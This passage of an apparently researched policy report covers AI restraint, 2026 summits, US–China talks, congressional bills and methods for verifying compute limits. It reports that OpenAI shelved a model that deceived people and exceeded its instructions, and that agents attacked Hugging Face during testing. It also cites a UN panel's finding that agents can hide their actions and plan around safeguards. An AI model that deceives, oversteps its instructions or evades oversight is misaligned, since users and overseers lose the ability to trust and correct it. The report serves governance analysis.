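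A company can also hold back without a treaty, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. The first time, after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great costs and delays to its research. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

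OpenAI published that account on 18 August and launched GPT-6 Astra 16 days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model was the first that the company had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

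The second decision was not to release OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

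GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after that announcement. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new top model than if OpenAI had released one in October as planned. They could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and OpenAI also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the shelved generation. OpenAI was still competing with other developers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the new model cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI advertised the model's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work.

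The episode shows that a leading developer can cancel a major release because of its own safety tests, even during a race. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would wait for long. Kokotajlo had guessed that a company on the brink of an intelligence explosion might pause for a month but not for a year, and a delay of a few weeks fits that guess.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold this model back, since few customers want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but researchers thought might be dangerous. Withholding a model from customers also does not stop a company from building its successor, or prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in during internal testing.

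OpenAI's restraint may also depend on its rivals. In its April 2025 safety framework, the company wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The company has since promised to revise the framework. It also says it will advocate international standards for when development should slow or stop, which would make its restraint less dependent on what others do.

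### What AI shares with the successes

The historical record shows that people do not always build whatever they can. It is consistent with a strong tendency to build technologies that quickly give one rival power over another, as Dafoe's theory of competition predicts, and a weak tendency to build those that do not. A leading developer can also use this tendency as an excuse, since a developer that says nobody can slow down is partly describing its own decision. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with two historians' remark that believing technology drives history has real consequences, whether or not the belief is true.

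AI shares some helpful features with the technologies that were successfully held back. A few companies once made most of the world's CFCs, and only a few can now build the most capable AI systems. Those companies depend on even fewer suppliers for advanced chips. Large data centres are hard to hide. Existing AI could also partly substitute for superintelligence, because people could keep many of the benefits of AI during a halt to more powerful systems.

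However, the incentive to keep developing AI is much stronger than the incentive was for CFCs or cloning. Grace argues that this could change, because a machine that would destroy its owner is worthless to everyone. She illustrates the point with a game in which two players each own 10 units. Building AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. If anyone builds, there is also some chance that both lose everything.

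At a 50% chance of disaster, each player does best to copy the other. With the same payoffs, building is always the better choice below 45% and never above 90%. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, which would make this game an ordinary arms race. But she made up the payoffs, and extinction is surely worse than losing a war. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, restraint would become an equilibrium at a risk of about 8%. Better evidence about the danger could therefore partly substitute for a treaty, if the builders believe it.

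AI has produced no evidence of danger as clear as the ozone hole or Hiroshima. Cheating would also be harder to detect than with CFCs, especially if it involved research on algorithms instead of a large training run. AI looks more like biological weapons in this respect, since a laboratory can do useful and forbidden work in the same building. AI is also worth far more to the civilian economy than atomic energy was in 1946, and private companies are building it, so governments would have to restrain an industry as well as one another.

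An international rule on AI may also take too long. Suppose the count starts in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement warning of extinction. A rule that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would then come into force in 2038, or in 2048 if it took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either could arrive before superintelligence on the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts, but both would be too late if Patel is right about 2030.

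The successful agreements also survived violations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty continued after North Korea built a bomb, and the Montreal Protocol continued after factories in China released a banned gas. An agreement on superintelligence might not survive even one successful violation. Governments could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level they think is dangerous, as MIRI's proposed treaty tries to do. But a wider margin would require them to give up more useful AI and would increase the temptation to cheat.

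## What governments had agreed by December 2026, and whether compliance could be checked

A limit on AI is of little use unless rival governments accept it, give someone the power to enforce it, and can check that the others comply. By December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to limit how capable AI could become or how fast it could improve. Existing institutions may be incapable of producing such an agreement, or the people who run them may so far have been unwilling. The difference matters for the timing premise because a president can change his mind in a week, but an inspection system takes much longer to build.

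### Four summits and no binding limit

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In Seoul the following May, sixteen AI companies promised to publish the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. But each company chose its own limit, and nobody could enforce the promise.

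The French hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on investment and practical uses, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. A year later in Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed the closing declaration, which was voluntary like the others.

The summits helped governments study the problem. Britain founded AISI around the time of the first summit, and several other countries set up similar institutes. But AISI's staff rely on developers' permission to test frontier models, because no law requires developers to give them access.

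Binding rules have come from legislatures instead. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law limits how fast a company may improve its AI.

### The United Nations in September 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern it. Neither can make rules that bind states. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI was advancing at "runaway speed", according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026).

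At the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations mentioned AI in their speeches, up from five delegations four years earlier. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) attributes these figures to the Assembly's president. More delegations mentioned AI than mentioned climate change.

#### The scientific panel's warning

The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published their first brief on 21 September, about the break-in at Hugging Face. They define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that all three had come together in a real system. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss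 of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

The panel bases this on two findings. The more immediate is that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices, which a company can correct. The more serious is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Safeguards designed today might then fail against agents that understand and plan around them. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

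Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties are a problem for a body that governments are supposed to trust as a neutral judge. They cast less doubt on the facts of the break-in, which OpenAI and three outside investigators had documented separately.

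#### The call led by Finland and Norway

On the same day as the panel's warning, Finland and Norway published a joint statement by heads of state and other senior leaders. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 first signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. They declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and made three requests:

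1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

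The third request comes closest to what an agreement on superintelligence would need, but it is also the most cautious. The signatories agreed only to explore creating an institution. They didn't define the thresholds or ask anyone to slow down, and the only duty they named for states that cross a threshold is to meet.

One more country had joined by the next day, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so the signatories could not impose testing on most frontier developers by regulating their own companies.

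Other countries have some influence over the United States and China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urges every country to bar companies from its market if they don't meet basic safety requirements. A country can do this without waiting for Washington or Beijing. This would reduce a developer's income but wouldn't directly stop research in another country.

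#### Guterres asks for pacing and Trump refuses

A week before the leaders' speeches, Guterres had responded to the developers' proposals. He said that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if companies paused in isolation, unevenly and without a way for anyone to verify it, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Favaro and Clark of Anthropic had made much the same point in June.

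In his final address to the General Assembly on 22 September, the UN Secretary-General urged leaders to regulate AI (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). He wanted a multilateral framework to manage its risks, and he wanted the countries that lead in AI to be more open about new dangers. Aguirre quotes his call for "responsible pacing". The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* that he compared AI to nuclear weapons, because Cold War rivals had also recognised that they needed to manage a shared existential danger.

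Later the same day, President Trump said he totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, which he now wanted people to call "super intelligence" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He said the Justice Department would watch AI closely and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that earlier that month he had called the existential danger a hoax and said the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

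He objected to control by international bodies, but he has been much more willing to use American power over the same companies. In the post about the hoax, he wrote that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over them. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks earlier in 2026 to comply with American export controls. Those controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals rather than to prevent a loss of control, but the suspension shows that the US government can interrupt a frontier developer's work.

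President Macron rejected dependence on either superpower. He proposed that other countries pool money and computing power to build their own frontier model and let everyone use it. This would spread the benefits of AI more widely, but it would also add another competitor to the race and give everyone access to a frontier model.

#### What the developers told the Security Council

On 23 September, France brought the heads of three AI companies before the UN Security Council. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

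Their specific requests, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped on standards and incident reports. Altman wanted common ways to measure capabilities and a fast system for classifying incidents. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. OpenAI would struggle to meet that test, given Pachocki's doubts about the state of alignment and monitoring.

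Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. A bioweapons ban would not slow AI development, but it would be easier to accept than a limit on the pace of development, because few governments would have to give up anything they want.

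Clément Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what an agent did and in what order. He warned against frightening stories about AI and thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have it. To prevent this, he wanted more open-source AI. That would help defenders, but inspectors would find it harder to keep track of capable systems that anybody could download.

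#### After New York

At a special summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework with independent and credible oversight. The participants' own call to action focused on investment in AI for poorer countries. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Such pools could become part of a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with access to computing power offered instead of peaceful nuclear technology.

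Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor would have to meet the deadline. Britain may provide another route to a global AI agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker one while Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

### What the United States and China committed to

The United States and China also met separately. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) covers the first, and columnist Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the second.

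| Meeting | What the two sides were said to have agreed | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Regular talks on AI, and a channel for AI incidents | An American announcement |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
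| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

Voice of America noted that the last of these appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Without an agreed text, either government could later deny having promised anything, or say that "involved" meant something much weaker than the other had understood.

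The incident channel may be the most useful result. A direct line would let each government tell the other that it had lost control of a system and was not attacking, which could prevent the kind of confusion that RAND's players faced. But the channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't require either country to build less.

Even so, the talks weaken the claim that the two governments cannot cooperate. Both now say publicly that AI needs human control or guardrails, and they have a forum to discuss what that means. They have not yet traded any restraints that would be a significant sacrifice for either.

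### The bills before Congress

The United States could regulate its own companies without China's permission. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

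| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties; the government may require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

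A rule about release would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face, because they had not been released. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of catching them. The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that would clearly give the government the power to control the pace of development. Its evaluators would work for the state, which partly answers Karpf's objection that a company can send away the people it has invited in.

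The midterm elections in November made such a law much more likely. Democrats won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. AI was a newly prominent issue, but it didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well and the industry's groups did poorly, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

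Trump would still have to sign a bill, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months later. Even if the new Congress passed the act on its first day and Trump signed it at once, those measures would not begin until July 2028. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers at about that time.

### What inspectors could establish

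A government that slows its own companies will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Verification means the technical and legal methods for finding out. Most proposals rely on computing hardware, because advanced chips are physical objects that come from very few factories and need a lot of electricity.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods and groups them by how much help they need from the country under suspicion. Methods such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers need almost none. Others need permission to enter data centres, chip factories or the offices of AI developers. The rest depend on the chips themselves, which could report their location or what they are doing.

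#### Data centres and power

How much an outside observer can learn about a training run depends on its size. The following estimates assume a 100-day run on chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and use 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power | American homes that use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the limit in MIRI's treaty) | About 120 | 0.16 megawatts | About 130 |
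| 10²⁶ | About 12,000 | 16 megawatts | About 13,000 |
| 10²⁸ | About 1.2 million | 1,600 megawatts | About 1.3 million |

A site in the bottom row needs its own substations and enormous cooling equipment. Analysts already find such sites in satellite photographs and planning documents, and estimate their capacity from their rooftop cooling equipment. Inspectors could use the same methods to make a fairly complete list of the largest data centres. They couldn't find the runs in the top row this way, because those runs use no more power than many ordinary buildings. MIRI's treaty would address these smaller runs by tracking chips from the factory.

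#### Chips

New chips are easier to count than those already in use. Almost all of the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, where inspectors could register each one before it is sold. But millions are already in use, and companies have resold some of them or moved them between countries, so inspectors would have to piece together an inventory from sales records and visits.

Timing a signal can also help to verify where a registered chip is. An inspector's computer sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer, because the signal has to travel there and back. Nvidia has built optional location software for its customers that works partly this way. An agreement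 between rivals would need a stricter version, because neither side would rely on software that the other could alter.

#### What the chips are computing

A data centre can serve customers, predict the weather or train a more powerful AI. Its power use shows that the chips are busy but reveals little about what they are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to find out. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the records account for the snapshots, partly by repeating small parts of the training.

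Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. If a forbidden run uses a fraction *f* of the chips at a site and inspectors check *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding the run = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a run uses 5% of a site's chips, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million. If the run uses 0.1%, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance. The method works only if the snapshots are genuine and the inspectors know about the site.

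Checking also has to protect secrets, which inspections under the Baruch Plan could not do. An AI company's model could be worth far more to a rival than the assurance the rival gets from checking. Britain and Norway spent years on a similar problem in nuclear disarmament. They built a device that measures a sealed object and shows whether it passes the test for a warhead without revealing its design. An AI version would report only whether a training run had stayed within the limit. Both sides would have to examine the device closely enough to trust it.

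#### Research, stolen models and people

The activities that are hardest to verify leave little physical trace. A researcher can think of a better algorithm without using any chips, although testing it on a large scale would take many. Inspectors could monitor those tests, interview staff and protect whistleblowers, but they could not establish that nobody had found a better algorithm.

Inspectors also could not rule out that somebody holds a copy of a stolen model, which is just a large computer file. If chips were registered, inspectors might be able to find where somebody was running the model for many users. A developer can also publish a model for anybody to download, as several Chinese companies do, and inspectors cannot recover all the copies. An agreement would therefore work better if it took effect before developers built the models it was meant to prevent.

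People already carry out some inspections inside AI developers. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff received access similar to that of employees in October. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements made the next month with four outside organisations. These evaluators are learning what to look for inside a frontier developer, which future inspectors would need to know. But they work by invitation and within limits their hosts agreed to, and no comparable evaluators report to a rival government.

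#### How long it would take

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how two states that distrust each other could check compliance if each used thousands of advanced chips. It identifies six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Used together, several imperfect methods could catch violations that one of them missed. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that nobody has yet built or stress-tested much of the technology.

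This seems to conflict with the judgement of Scher and colleagues at MIRI that their treaty would have been technically sufficient in late 2025. Much of the difference comes from what each agreement forbids. If large training runs are banned, inspectors mainly have to confirm that big groups of chips are switched off, absent or doing one of a few permitted jobs. If developers may continue at a slower pace, as most of the 2026 pacing proposals assume, inspectors have to measure what a busy data centre is doing. A halt is therefore easier to verify than a slowdown, though much harder for governments to accept.

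The type of equipment also affects how long preparation takes. Inspectors can use satellite images and company records immediately. Monitoring devices that attach to existing chips must first be developed and tested against attempts to defeat them. Monitoring features inside the chip require a new chip design, which typically takes a few years, and the new chips then have to replace the old ones. If every new chip had these features from a certain date and the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips without them would still provide 40% of that power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

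### Where the shortfall lies

The largest shortfall in 2026 was in political will in Washington and Beijing. The clearest evidence is that neither government signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for governments to coordinate standards, share incident reports and explore an institution. These were modest steps that required no new technology. The American president went further and rejected international control in principle.

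Governments lack the legal authority to control the pace of AI development mostly because the leading ones have not yet seriously tried to use their institutions for this purpose, though those institutions are also slow. The US government can already interrupt its companies' work for other reasons, and Congress could give it the power to control their pace. No international body has such authority, but states created the International Atomic Energy Agency when they wanted a nuclear inspectorate, and they could create a similar body for AI.

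Existing verification methods could support an agreement about the largest data centres, and probably a temporary halt to the largest training runs. They could not yet support a finely adjusted limit on the pace of AI development between governments that distrust each other, and probably no method could fully verify a ban on research. Governments can pay engineers to build monitoring devices and try to defeat them without trusting one another or committing to a treaty, so the slow start on this work is also partly due to a lack of will.

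Governments that wait until they want a slowdown before preparing to verify it could be unable to verify it in time. A government that decided in 2028 to seek a verified slowdown might still need years to prepare the chips, devices and inspectors. If AI could do most of the research that improves AI by then, the government would have to settle for a cruder agreement that it could check immediately, such as switching off the largest data centres, or trust its rivals to comply without being able to check.
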